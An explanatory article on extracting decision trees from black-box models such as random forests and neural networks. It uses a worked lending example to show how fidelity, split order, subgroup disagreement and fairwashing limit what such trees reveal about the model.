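# How to learn what a model does from a large decision tree extracted from it

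## What an extracted tree is and why reading its splits is not enough

A decision tree is a model that reaches its output through a series of simple tests. Each internal node tests one feature of the input, such as whether an applicant's income is above some threshold, and the result of this test, called a split, determines which of two branches the input follows. An input starts at the root, the node at the top, and ends at a leaf, a node with no further tests. The sequence of test results along the way is a path, and every input that reaches a given leaf gets the same output. A small tree is as easy to follow as a flow chart, so researchers have long favoured trees when a person has to understand the decision.

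Neural networks and random forests (large collections of trees that vote) have nothing comparable to follow. One remedy is to keep such a model and train a decision tree, called the extracted tree, to imitate it. The analyst treats the model as a black box, giving it inputs and observing its outputs without needing to know how it works inside. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, 2018) lists "surrogate", "proxy" and "shadow" model as other names for this kind of stand-in. Fidelity is the share of a stated set of inputs on which the tree and the model give the same output. If fidelity is high, an analyst who finds a defect in the tree has some reason to suspect the same defect in the model, which is most of the method's appeal.

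In this invented example, a lender's black-box model uses four independent yes/no features: income above a threshold (I), which half of the applicants have; a stable job (S, 60%); a guarantor (G, 20%); and a previous default on a loan (D, 20%). The extracted tree tests income first. If income is high, it tests for a stable job and approves applicants who have one. It tests all other applicants for a guarantor and, if they have one, for a previous default. It approves those with a guarantor and no default. The tree has six splits and seven leaves. The share of applicants at each leaf is the product of the percentages along its path. For example, the leaf for high income, no stable job, a guarantor and no default has 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%, of applicants.

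| Path | Share of applicants | Output |
|---|---|---|
| I, S | 30% | approve |
| I, not S, G, not D | 3.2% | approve |
| I, not S, G, D | 0.8% | deny |
| I, not S, not G | 16% | deny |
| not I, G, not D | 8% | approve |
| not I, G, D | 2% | deny |
| not I, not G | 40% | deny |

The three approving leaves together cover 41.2% of applicants. One sentence describes the same behaviour: approve exactly when the applicant has a high income and a stable job, or a guarantor and no previous default.

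### How to extract a tree

The obvious way to extract a tree is to take the black-box model's training data, replace the recorded outcomes with the model's outputs, and run a standard tree-learning program such as CART. But every split divides the remaining examples, so the splits near the bottom rest on very few of them. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) worked with a random forest that predicts diabetes risk from 384 features, and they had 404 patients to train on. If those patients were spread evenly over 16 leaves, each leaf would have about 25. A split chosen from 384 features using only 25 patients could easily be a fluke.

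But a black-box model can label inputs that nobody ever recorded. Craven and Shavlik (1996) used this fact in TREPAN, an early extraction method described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN uses a trained neural network as an oracle, which labels any input it is given. To choose a split at a node, TREPAN collects the conditions on the path to that node, generates random inputs that satisfy them (drawing each feature from its own distribution in the training data), and runs the network on them. A node deep in the tree can therefore have as many examples as the root. In the experiments, every split was based on at least 1,000 examples.

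TREPAN also has a rule for where to grow next. It expands the node with the highest value of

$$\text{reach} \times (1 - \text{fidelity}),$$

where reach is the fraction of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. Take the lender's tree after its first split. Half of all applicants have a high income, and the label "approve" would be right for 66.4% of them, which gives 0.5 × 0.336 = 0.168. For the other half the label "deny" would be right 84% of the time, which gives 0.08. The high-income side comes first, because that is where the tree still makes most of its mistakes.

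The splits in a TREPAN tree can combine several features. An m-of-n split lists n conditions and sends an input down the "yes" branch if at least m of them hold. Two such splits can express the whole lending rule. The first checks for both "high income" and "stable job", and if that fails, the second checks for both "guarantor" and "no default". Each split takes longer to read, but a tree can need far fewer of them. On a dataset about protein-coding regions of DNA, Craven and Shavlik got trees with 10 splits on average, compared with 155 for C4.5, a conventional program that learned from the data directly. Those 10 splits contained 36 conditions, so counting splits somewhat overstates the reduction, though it is still large.

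The method of Bastani and colleagues keeps the idea of querying the model and goes back to splits on a single feature. It starts with a description of the inputs. From the training data the program fits a mixture of Gaussians: a number of bell-shaped clouds whose weighted sum approximates how real inputs spread out. The clouds are axis-aligned, which means that within any one cloud the features vary independently. (For the lender, whose features are yes/no and independent, the four percentages do the same job.)

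The tree begins as a single leaf with the most common output. Before splitting a leaf, the program gathers the constraints on the path to it. However long the path, these reduce to at most one lower and one upper bound per feature, so they describe a box. The program then picks a cloud with probability proportional to the cloud's weight times the portion of it inside the box. It draws each feature separately from the part of that feature's bell curve within its bounds. The features can be drawn separately because they are independent within a cloud, and every input drawn this way lands in the box.

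An older method, the born-again trees of Breiman and Shang, draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the node. This is inefficient deep in the tree, where few inputs reach each node. For example, only 4% of the lender's applicants reach the default test on the high-income side, so collecting 1,000 usable inputs there would take about 25,000 draws, compared with 1,000 for direct sampling.

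Next, the program runs the black-box model on the sampled inputs and considers every possible split, meaning every feature with every threshold. It scores a split by how much it reduces Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the outputs are. For the inputs that satisfy a set of conditions C, the weighted impurity is

$$H(C) = \Big(1 - \sum_{y} \Pr[f(x) = y \mid C]^2\Big) \cdot \Pr[C],$$

where f is the black-box model and y runs over its possible outputs. With only two outputs and an approval rate p, the part in brackets equals 2p(1 − p). It is zero when all the outputs agree and largest when they divide evenly. The gain of a split is the impurity at the node minus the impurities of the two parts that the split creates.

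At the lender's root the approval rate is 41.2%, so the impurity is 2 × 0.412 × 0.588, or 0.485. Splitting on income produces two halves with approval rates of 66.4% and 16%. Their weighted impurities are 0.223 and 0.134, so the gain is 0.127. The same calculation gives 0.100 for the guarantor, 0.085 for the job and 0.006 for a previous default. Income has the largest gain, so the program splits on it first. It labels each new leaf with the most common output among the leaf's samples. It then keeps splitting whichever leaf offers the largest gain, until the tree reaches a preset size or no split offers any gain.

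Bastani and colleagues proved that, as the number of samples grows, the tree this procedure extracts converges to the one it would build from unlimited samples. They call that tree the exact greedy tree ("greedy" because each split is the best one available at that moment, regardless of later splits). For any tolerance, say 1% of inputs, and any small probability of failure, some number of samples per node is enough for the two trees to agree on all but 1% of inputs, except with that small probability. The proof assumes that the inputs have a continuous, bounded density over a bounded range, which means cutting off the far tails of the Gaussians. It also assumes that no two splits tie for best and, for simplicity, that the trees are complete down to some fixed depth.

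The theorem does not specify how many samples are enough. It compares the extracted tree with the exact greedy tree, not with the black-box model, so it implies nothing about fidelity. A greedy tree can match the model poorly even with unlimited samples. Suppose a model approves applicants who have exactly one of two features, and half of the applicants have each feature, independently of the other. Knowing either feature alone leaves the approval rate at 50%, so splitting on either one has no gain. The exact procedure therefore stops at the root with a tree of one leaf, although three splits would reproduce the model perfectly.

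The paper ends with two suggestions for future work: a better description of the inputs than a mixture of Gaussians, and "new ways to gain insight from the extracted decision trees". *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), a workshop paper from the same year, ends with the same two suggestions. The size of these trees helps explain why new ways to gain insight are needed, even though the tree is supposed to be the readable object.

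### Why fidelity costs size

A leaf can give only one output. Wherever the black-box model gives different outputs to inputs that share a leaf, the tree is wrong about some of them, and the usual cure is another split. Here is the lender's tree as the 2017 procedure would grow it, one split at a time:

| Splits | New test | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (deny everyone) | 58.8% |
| 1 | income | 75.2% |
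| 2 | job, for high incomes | 88.8% |
| 3 | guarantor, for low incomes | 94.8% |
| 4 | guarantor, for high incomes without a stable job | 97.2% |
| 5 | default, for low incomes with a guarantor | 99.2% |
| 6 | default, for high incomes without a stable job but with a guarantor | 100% |

The first three splits raise fidelity by 36 points, while the last three double the size of the tree and add 5.2 points. This is normal because the procedure fixes the biggest confusions first, and the remaining ones are scattered over ever smaller groups.

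Continuous features make this problem worse. If a model approves everyone whose savings exceed their debts, the boundary between approval and denial is a diagonal line on a plot of savings against debts. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate that line with a staircase, and halving the error takes roughly twice as many steps. Craven and Shavlik limited the number of splits in TREPAN for this sort of reason, warning that in some domains a faithful description of a network may need "very large trees". Hall describes the alternative, a shallow surrogate tree, as a low-fidelity flow chart of the model.

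A larger tree is not always more faithful. A tree with more splits than its samples can support starts to fit noise, and its fidelity on new inputs can fall. The extra sampling is meant to prevent this, so the better the extraction method, the more an analyst gains by letting the tree grow.

A tree whose longest path has d tests can have up to 2<sup>d</sup> leaves. Four tests allow 16 leaves and 15 splits, which was the limit in the TREPAN experiments and the size of the 31-node tree in the 2017 diabetes study. Ten tests allow 1,024 leaves, and twenty allow over a million. Most trees stay well below the maximum (the lender's longest path has four tests and the tree has seven leaves), but even a few hundred leaves are too many to read carefully. Size is most of what makes an extracted tree hard to understand. *ReasonX* (2026), a paper on reasoning over trees with logical queries, calls decision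 trees inherently transparent and intelligible "unless their size is large".

### What the splits hide

Reading a large tree split by split is tedious, and adding up the findings can also give the wrong answer. The lender's tree is already big enough to show how this happens.

The tree tests for a guarantor and then for a default in two places, once for applicants with a low income and once for those with a high income and no stable job. To the lender, these tests are a single second route to approval. The tree has to repeat them because its branches never rejoin, so each of the two ways of failing the first route needs its own copy of the second. Pagallo named this the replication problem in *Learning DNF by Decision Trees* in 1989. Her example has the same form as the lending rule, with five features: approve if x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> hold, or if x<sub>3</sub>, x<sub>4</sub> and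 x<sub>5</sub> all hold. Even the smallest possible tree for that rule contains the last three tests twice.

Each new route to approval adds one clause to the rule in words but more than doubles the number of splits in the tree. Suppose the lender adds a third route that depends on two further features. Each of the four leaves that deny now needs a copy of the new two-test route, so the tree goes from 6 splits to 14. A fourth such route takes it to 30, and ten routes take it to 2,046.

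*Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) lists identical subtrees among the limitations of decision trees, and treats them as a problem of computing efficiency. They are a bigger problem for someone trying to learn about a model, because in practice the copies may differ. If the program stops the lender's tree at five splits, fidelity is 99.2%, but only the low-income copy includes the test for a previous default. A reader would wrongly conclude that the model ignores previous defaults when income is high. The test is missing from the high-income copy only because the program ran out of splits before adding it.

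People tend to take the features at the top of a tree as the ones that matter most, and the researchers who build these trees encourage them. In their workshop paper, Bastani and colleagues defended greedy splitting as a natural fit for interpretability because "more relevant features occur higher in the tree". Hall reports the common assumption that features which appear high and often in a surrogate tree are important to the model. Hall tested this on simulated data with twelve features, only four of which affected the outcome, and the surrogate tree displayed those four prominently. Height is a decent guide when some features matter a lot and the rest not at all.

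It is a bad guide to the order among features that do matter. Approval rates at the lender differ by 56 percentage points between applicants with and without a guarantor, and by 50 points between high and low incomes, yet income sits at the root. The reason lies in the gain formula. For a yes/no feature that a share s of inputs have, and a yes/no output, the gain works out as

$$\text{gain} = 2\,s\,(1 - s) \times (\text{difference in approval rates})^2.$$

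Half of the applicants have a high income and a fifth have a guarantor, so s(1 − s) is 0.25 for income and 0.16 for the guarantor, which is enough to reverse the order. Gain measures how well a feature sorts the whole population, so a rare feature can be decisive for the people who have it and still have a lower gain than a more common feature.

Worse, the model does not determine the order of the splits. A second tree could test for a guarantor at the root, then for a default, and test income and job only for applicants whom the guarantor route does not approve. This tree also has six splits and seven leaves, and it gives the same output as the first for every applicant. Income is at the top of the first tree but one or two levels down in the second, even though the black-box model is the same.

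Something similar happens with real data. Bastani and colleagues trained random forests to predict whether breast cancer would recur within 24 months, and deliberately left in a feature that gives the answer away, the time until recurrence. That feature appeared in all ten of the small trees they extracted, but at the top of only six. They also extracted trees from forests that predict students' grades. Gender appeared in seven of ten trees, always at the fourth or fifth level, so anyone who read only the top three levels would have missed it. In those seven trees, it shifted the predicted grade by about half a point out of 20 on average.

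*Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) suggests that the order of splits may be least fixed at the top of the tree. The study collected sets of trees that score almost as well as the best one on the same data, and checked how often each split was the greedy choice, the one with the highest gain. The proportion was generally lower near the root and rose towards the leaves. So a tree can do nearly as well as the best without having the highest-gain feature at the top. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* notes that even a slight variation in a split near the root can produce a completely new structure below it.

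A single path can also mislead. Suppose an applicant has a high income, no stable job, a guarantor and no previous default. The tree approves her, and her path lists all four facts, but the guarantor and the clean record would have been enough whatever her income and job. A lender who copied the path into a letter would wrongly tell her that her income had helped. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found such unnecessary tests even in provably optimal trees.

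## Checking what the tree can show about the model

The lender's six-split tree gives the same output as the model for every applicant, so whatever is true of the tree's approvals is also true of the model's. Few real extracted trees match their model this closely. Before drawing conclusions from one, an analyst should check how often it agrees with the model on new inputs, on which kinds of inputs the two disagree, whether they use the same features, and whether a second extraction would produce the same tree.

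### Fidelity on new inputs

Fidelity should be measured on inputs that were not used to build the tree. Otherwise, a tree that fits noise in its samples will look more faithful than it is. Hall recommends always reporting an error measure for a surrogate tree, since there are few theoretical guarantees that the tree behaves like the model.

Plain agreement is a poor measure when one output is rare. Suppose a model flags 1% of card payments as fraud. A tree with a single leaf that never flags anything agrees with the model 99% of the time. For yes/no outputs, Bastani and colleagues therefore used the F<sub>1</sub> score, which comes to

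$$F_1 = \frac{2B}{T + M},$$

where T is the number of inputs that the tree flags, M is the number that the model flags, and B is the number that both flag. The score is 1 when the two sets coincide. The fraud tree flags nothing, so B is zero and so is its score. If the lender's tree stops after three splits, it approves 40% of applicants, the model approves 41.2% and both approve 38%, which gives a score of 0.94.

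For numerical outputs they used the mean squared error, whose square root is a typical distance between the tree's output and the model's. On the student grades, which go up to 20, it was about 0.6 points for a tree extracted from a random forest and about 2 points for one extracted from a neural network. So the same method on the same data copied the random forest closely but the neural network only roughly. The half-point effect of gender is smaller than either distance, so an analyst would want to confirm it on the model itself.

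The tree's fidelity to the model is separate from the model's accuracy. A forest that predicted prostate cancer outcomes scored 0.749 against the actual outcomes, while the tree extracted from it scored 0.900 against the forest's predictions. A faithful tree reproduces the model's mistakes, which is what someone looking for defects in the model wants.

Any fidelity figure is subject to sampling error. The diabetes study had 174 test patients, and 95% agreement on that many inputs has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The figure also applies only to the population that supplied the inputs. If next year's applicants have different incomes and jobs, the tree and the model may disagree on more of them.

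### Where the disagreements fall

Overall fidelity is an average over leaves, each weighted by its share of the inputs. The lender's three-split tree has a fidelity of 94.8%, but this figure does not describe any of its leaves:

| Leaf | Share of applicants | Tree's output | Fidelity in the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, S | 30% | approve | 100% |
| I, not S | 20% | deny | 84% |
| not I, G | 10% | approve | 80% |
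| not I, not G | 40% | deny | 100% |

The tree always matches the model for the 70% of applicants who reach two of its leaves, and a reader can rely on those leaves. In the other two, it is wrong about roughly one applicant in six, so it does not reliably show how the model treats high earners without a stable job.

Checking each leaf separately takes more data than most test sets contain. A leaf with 4% of the inputs would receive about seven of those 174 patients. But the analyst can generate a thousand more inputs for any leaf and label them with the model, as the extraction program does. The resulting figure is only as realistic as the generated inputs, so the few real inputs in the leaf are still worth checking.

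Often the question concerns a group that does not line up with the leaves, such as women or applicants from one region. Suppose the overall fidelity is F and the group makes up a share s of the population. The tree and the model disagree on a share 1 − F of the population. If the disagreement rate within the group is d, the group's disagreements make up a share s × d of the population, and this cannot exceed the total. Therefore

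$$d \le \frac{1 - F}{s}.$$

If a tree has 95% fidelity on 1,000 applicants, it disagrees with the model on 50 of them. If all 50 belong to a group that makes up 14% of applicants, or 140 people, fidelity within that group is only 64%. If a group makes up 5% of applicants or less, the tree could disagree with the model on every member and still have 95% fidelity overall.

The three-split tree is an example of this worst case. Applicants who have a guarantor but lack either a high income or a stable job make up 14% of the total. The tree matches the model for only 63% of them, but for every other applicant. Nobody intended the disagreements to fall in one group. They do because the splits for the less common route to approval come last.

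*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) compared the fidelity of several explanation methods across demographic groups in four widely used datasets and found gaps of up to 7% between groups. These gaps are far smaller than the worst case, but the comparison covers only groups recorded in the data.

*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) summarizes such gaps with two figures: the largest distance between any group's fidelity and the average across groups, and the average difference in fidelity between groups. The three-split tree has 74% fidelity for applicants with a guarantor and 100% for those without. Their average is 87%, so the first figure is 13 points and the second is 26 points. An analyst who plans to say anything about a group should report that group's fidelity alongside the overall fidelity.

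### Why "never" does not carry over

A rule that holds without exception in a tree can have exceptions in the model. The lender's five-split tree, which lacks the default test on its high-income side, never denies an applicant who has both a high income and a guarantor, but the model denies such applicants if they have no stable job and a previous default. They are the 0.8% of applicants that the tree gets wrong, or 8,000 people in a population of a million.

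The tree does limit how many exceptions the model can make to a rule. Applicants with a high income and a guarantor make up 10% of the total, so by the bound at most 0.8/10, or 8%, of them can be exceptions. The true figure here is also 8%. The limit stays above zero whenever fidelity is below 100%, so it can't rule out rare exceptions, which may be just what an auditor is looking for.

Claims that the model sometimes does something are safer. The five-split tree approves everyone with a low income, a guarantor and no default, and this group is 8% of all applicants. The tree disagrees with the model on only 0.8% of all applicants, so the people in this group whom the model approves must make up at least 7.2% of all applicants. In general, if the tree does something for a share of inputs larger than 1 − F, the model must do it for some of those inputs.

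A "never" claim is still useful as a lead, because the analyst can test it by querying the model. If 8% of applicants in the region are exceptions, 50 random queries there have a 98% chance of finding at least one. If n random queries find no exception, the analyst can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 3/n of the region, or about 1% for 300 queries.

To get to zero, someone has to test every possible input or prove the claim from the model's inner workings. Testing every input is easy in the lender's case, where four yes/no features allow only 16 kinds of applicant, but infeasible with a few hundred features.

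### Whether the tree uses the same features

Fidelity measures how often the outputs agree, so it can miss large differences in how they depend on the features. Suppose an analyst reverses each applicant's entry for previous default, changes nothing else, and runs the model and the tree again. The lender's model changes its decision for 14% of applicants, who are all those with a guarantor who don't qualify through income and job. The five-split tree changes its output for only 10%, because it is missing a default test. It therefore misses more than a quarter of the cases in which a default would change the model's decision, even though it agrees with the model on 99.2% of the unaltered applicants.

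This reversal test works on any black box. Hall recommends something similar, which is to read the tree alongside plots of how the model's own output moves as one feature varies. If the output changes when only one feature does, the model uses that feature, whether or not it appears in the tree. (The converse needs the same care as any "never" claim.)

When the model is a random forest, researchers can look inside it and compare the features directly. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 12 methods of approximating a forest with something readable, and for an ordinary decision tree trained on the real outcomes as a reference. The study used 11 simulations, each run 100 times, in which the researchers knew which variables mattered. It also used 67 public datasets, 28 with numerical outcomes and 39 with categories. Most of the tree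 methods required every leaf to hold at least 10% of the training data, so those trees had at most ten leaves.

They compared the readable model's predictions with the forest's, using the typical error or the share of mismatched categories. They also compared its structure with that of the forest's individual trees, using the average proportion of variables whose use differed.

The best method depended on the measure. For numerical outcomes, SLIM, which grows a small tree and puts a simple regression formula in each leaf, came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 datasets. For categorical outcomes, a rule-extraction method called inTrees had the best average rank, followed by two kinds of tree trained on the forest's outputs. One of these, plain CART, did best on the largest datasets and was the closest method in the study to a basic extracted tree.

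Picking the forest's most typical tree gave the highest structural agreement of any method on the public datasets, but it matched numerical predictions comparatively poorly. In two of the simulations, this method reproduced the forest's use of variables better than any other but matched its predictions worst.

The opposite also happened in a simulation where the outcome depended on whether exactly one of two features was present, and 18 other features were irrelevant. RuleFit, which combines rules with a regression, matched the forest's predictions best there but had low structural agreement. Mairhöfer and colleagues concluded that matching predictions alone does not justify treating a readable model's decisions as the forest's own.

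A tree that closely matches a forest's structure will include irrelevant variables, because forests split on those too. In that simulation, the most typical tree used both relevant features and most of the irrelevant ones, while inTrees and a method that builds a new representative tree used only the two relevant features. A reader needs to see the irrelevant variables to understand what the forest does, but is better off without them when trying to learn what drives the outcome. The typical tree was also hard to read, with 25 to 76 splits in the simulations with categories and 671 in one of the others, while most of the competing methods needed fewer than ten.

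The study covers only random forests, and its structural measure ignores thresholds and how the variables combine. Several methods failed on some of the data, and one produced results for just 13 of the 28 numerical datasets. The rankings are therefore rough, but the two kinds of agreement diverged in both simulated and real data.

### Whether a second extraction gives the same tree

Extraction relies on random samples, so running it twice on the same model can produce two different trees. At the root of the lender's tree, the gain for income is only a little higher than the gain for a guarantor. With only a hundred sampled applicants, the guarantor would often have the higher gain by chance, which would change the root split and everything below it.

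Bastani and colleagues measured this on the diabetes forest. They extracted ten trees and, for every pair, calculated the share of nodes in the same position that tested the same feature at the same threshold. With 2,000 samples the average share was 0.52, compared with 0.22 for the older born-again trees, which discard most of what they sample. With 20,000 samples the figures were 0.67 and 0.25. Direct sampling makes the trees more consistent, and so does taking more samples. But even with 20,000 samples, about a third of the nodes differed between extractions, so an analyst with a single tree can't assume that any particular split would appear again if the extraction were repeated.

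This is a strict measure, because a single change near the root can alter every node beneath it. The lender's two equivalent six-split trees, for example, share no split at the same position. Low stability is therefore a reason to distrust the tree's layout (which feature comes first, which splits sit below which, and the exact thresholds), but not necessarily its outputs.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, tried to make the layout itself repeatable. At each node, their program finds the best split on generated inputs, much as the 2017 method does. It then estimates, for each competing split, the probability that it would beat the chosen one on a fresh sample of the same size. Adding these probabilities gives a cautious upper limit on the chance that the choice would change. If the total exceeds a tolerance such as 10%, the program draws more inputs and tries again.

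The number of inputs it needs follows from how random error shrinks. The lead of the best split over a competitor, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size. If n inputs give a lead of z standard errors and the tolerance requires a lead of z*, the program needs about

$$n' = n \left(\frac{z^*}{z}\right)^2$$

inputs. A 10% tolerance requires a lead of 1.28 standard errors. If 1,000 inputs give a lead of 0.5, the program needs about 6,600. Two splits that are nearly equally good can require enormous samples, and two that are exactly equal can never be separated, so the program stops at a preset cap and takes the current leader.

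In a simulation with only five features, Zhou and colleagues extracted a five-level tree from the same forest 100 times. The structure was the same every time when they allowed up to a million inputs per node, but it varied with caps of 10,000 and 100,000. Fidelity, the trees' agreement with the forest, averaged about 95%, and raising the cap barely improved it. An analyst who looked only at fidelity could not have told that the structure was partly due to chance.

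Zhou and colleagues also applied the method to a depression questionnaire with 88 questions and 836 respondents. The extracted tree uses at most five questions and matches the forest's prediction about 90% of the time. When they repeated the extraction 100 times with up to 500,000 generated inputs per split, the most common tree structure appeared 86 times. They warned that many published trees of this kind may reflect the particular sample more than the model. The warning is fair because most extractions use far fewer inputs. The diabetes trees in the 2017 user study, for example, used 1,000 per node.

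Even if repeated extractions give the same tree, that tree can still depend on chance in the model's training. Retraining the forest on new patients might give a different forest and so a different tree, and Zhou and colleagues left that source of variation to future work. They did study the variation that comes from random sampling during extraction. The easiest way to check for it is to run the extraction ten times with different random samples and keep only the findings that recur across the runs.

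### Faithful trees that mislead

The lender's features are independent of one another, but real features seldom are, so even perfect fidelity doesn't show that a tree uses the same features as the model. Suppose everyone from one ethnic group lived in one district, and nobody else did. A tree that tested the district could then give the same output for every person as a model that used ethnicity. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves that this can happen with perfect fidelity, using an example with two features that always have equal values. With real data the match is only approximate, but an explanation can come close whenever the other features are enough to reconstruct the one it leaves out.

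They then tested whether such explanations fool people who know the subject. From the records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail, they built a model that used race and gender, and three explanations of it as nested if-then rules. Forty-one law students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the actual rules, 9.1% said yes, as did 10% of those who saw an explanation that mentioned race and gender. For the two explanations that left out race and gender, 70% and 88% said yes. All three explanations had a fidelity between 97% and 99%, and the students had read a warning that the explanations were only correlational. Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages mean little, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

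A company could exploit this. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues define the term as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They showed on census and criminal-justice data that simple rule lists can approximate an unfair model with high fidelity while looking considerably fairer. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes the same danger for individual decisions. For example, a bank that favours one demographic group could tell a rejected applicant that a higher income would have helped.

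The group bound shows how far the model can differ from the tree within a group. Suppose a tree with 95% fidelity approves a group that makes up 14% of cases at the same rate as everyone else. If all the disagreements are cases in that group that the tree approves and the model denies, the model's approval rate is 36 percentage points lower for the group than for everyone else. So even a tree that relies on the right features can make a biased model look fair.

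One response is to let people question the model instead of giving them one finished explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more participants ask for explanations from different angles, such as how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to support a firm conclusion, though the result is close to the 9.1% among those who saw the real rules.

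Another reply is to look for causes rather than correlations. In the district example, an analyst can vary ethnicity and district separately in the model's inputs, and the output will change with ethnicity rather than district. Extraction methods that generate their own inputs do some of this automatically, because features that always go together in the records may vary separately in the generated data. However, some of the generated people could not exist, and the model's behaviour on them may not matter in practice.

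Both replies require access to the model. Anyone with access can also run the model on real applicants and compare approval rates between groups directly, without using the tree. The danger is greatest for outsiders who receive only the explanation. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that fairwashed explanations also match the model's decisions for people whose data wasn't used to build them, and can carry over to other models, so they expect detection to be difficult in practice.

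They suggest measuring the risk instead, by computing the range of unfairness among all explanations that reach a given fidelity. If every tree with 95% fidelity has an approval gap between 20 and 30 points, nobody can use a tree to present the model as fair without giving up fidelity. If the gaps range from 0 to 30 points, a single tree with no gap is hardly evidence that the model is fair.

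## Measuring effects and finding the groups where a feature matters

A feature's height in the tree is a poor measure of how much it matters, so an analyst who wants to know how much a previous default matters has to calculate its effect. The tree still narrows down where to look, because a feature can change the tree's output only for inputs that reach a node testing that feature.

### Overall effect, subgroup effect and share

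In their workshop paper, Bastani and colleagues used three quantities for this. The overall effect of a yes/no feature A is the difference in the model's average output between inputs that have the feature and inputs that don't:

$$\Delta = E[f(x) \mid A] - E[f(x) \mid \text{not } A].$$

If approval counts as 1 and denial as 0, the average output is the approval rate. The subgroup effect at a node N that tests A is the same difference among the inputs that reach N:

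$$\Delta_N = E[f(x) \mid N, A] - E[f(x) \mid N, \text{not } A].$$

If a share P of all inputs reach N, the subgroup accounts for this share of the overall effect:

$$\frac{P \cdot \Delta_N}{\Delta}.$$

At the lender, applicants with a previous default can get approval only if they have both a high income and a stable job, so 30% of them are approved, compared with 44% of applicants without a default. The overall effect of a default is therefore −0.14. The same calculation gives 0.56 for a guarantor, 0.504 for a high income and 0.42 for a stable job.

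| Node | Applicants who reach it | Subgroup effect | Share of overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (root) | 100% | 0.504 | 100% |
| Job, if I | 50% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Guarantor, if not I | 50% | 0.80 | 71% |
| Guarantor, if I and not S | 20% | 0.80 | 29% |
| Default, if not I and G | 10% | −1.00 | 71% |
| Default, if I, not S and G | 4% | −1.00 | 29% |

The last two rows are the most useful. A default decides the outcome for the 14% of applicants who reach these nodes and makes no difference for everyone else, so the average drop of 14 percentage points doesn't describe the effect on any individual applicant.

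The shares for each feature add up to 100% here because the features are independent, no path tests a feature twice and the tree matches the model exactly. They don't add up for the lender's five-split tree, whose only default node accounts for 71% of the effect measured on the model. The missing 29% means that the model uses defaults somewhere that the tree does not.

Shares are hard to interpret when a feature helps some people and hurts others. Suppose a feature raises the approval rate by 50 points in one half of the population and lowers it by 40 points in the other. The overall effect is 5 points, and the two halves account for 500% and −400% of it. If the two effects cancel exactly, the formula divides by zero. In such cases, reporting P × Δ<sub>N</sub> on its own is better. In this example, it is 25 points for the first half and −20 points for the second.

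All three formulas use the outputs of the black-box model, and the tree only picks out the subgroup. Taking the averages from the tree's leaves instead would add the tree's own errors, which can reach (1 − F)/s in a subgroup that makes up a share s of the population.

### Comparing people and changing them

The formula for Δ compares male students with female students, who may differ in other ways too, although Bastani and colleagues describe Δ as the effect of changing the gender label. Comparing groups and changing a feature give the same answer when features are independent, as at the lender, but can give different answers otherwise.

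Suppose nobody with a default has a guarantor, while 25% of the other applicants do. The share of applicants with a guarantor is still 20% overall. The approval rate is still 30% for people with a default, but for everyone else it is now 30% + 70% × 25% = 47.5%. The conditional difference has grown to 0.175, even though the lender's rule is the same.

To measure the effect of an intervention, the analyst runs the model twice, once with every applicant recorded as having a default and once with none. The approval rates are 30% and 44%, so the interventional effect is still 0.14. The extra 3.5 points in the conditional difference arise because people with a default also lack guarantors.

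On a tree, nobody needs to run anything twice. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, computed the average output with a feature A fixed at the value a from the leaves alone:

$$v(a) = \sum_{\text{leaves } \ell} c_\ell \cdot [a \text{ fits } \ell] \cdot \Pr[\text{the other features fit } \ell],$$

where c<sub>ℓ</sub> is the leaf's output and the bracket is 1 if the path to the leaf allows the value a, and 0 otherwise. In practice this means crossing out the tests on A. With a default entered for everyone, the only approving leaf left is the one for high income and a stable job, with 30% of applicants. With no default entered, the two guarantor leaves add 4% and 10%.

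Even the interventional effect is an average over two very different groups. Erasing the defaults of the 20% of people who have one would help none of them, because none of them has a guarantor. If the other 80% had a default, 17.5% of them would lose their approval, which accounts for the whole 14-point effect (80% × 17.5%). A charity that helps people clear their credit records would achieve nothing at this lender, although a reader of either figure would expect it to help.

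To answer the charity's question, the analyst has to average over the people concerned. In their other 2017 paper, Bastani and colleagues wrote such questions as

$$E[f(x) \mid C, \text{do}(C')] - E[f(x) \mid C],$$

where C describes the group and do(C′) sets a feature to a new value whatever it was before. With "has a default" as C and "no default" as C′, this comes to 30% minus 30%, which is zero.

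Interventions, like generated inputs, can create applicants who don't exist, in this example ones with both a guarantor and a default. The model still produces an output for them, which matters to an analyst who wants to know the lender's rule but not to someone forecasting next month's approvals.

### Gender and predicted grades

The student-grades study applied these formulas to random forests. In the seven trees that test gender, that test comes below the tests for grades in other classes and past failures. For the three forests whose trees left gender out, Bastani and colleagues still measured an average effect of 0.25 points, about half the average for the other seven.

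In one tree, 39.1% of students reached the node that tests gender. Among them, the forest's average prediction differed by 0.77 points between male and female students, and this subgroup accounted for 67.3% of the overall effect. The overall effect was therefore 0.391 × 0.77 / 0.673, or about 0.45 points. If gender is unrelated to which students reach the node, the difference among the remaining 60.9% was about 0.24 points, so the forest's dependence on gender was about three times as strong inside the subgroup as outside it.

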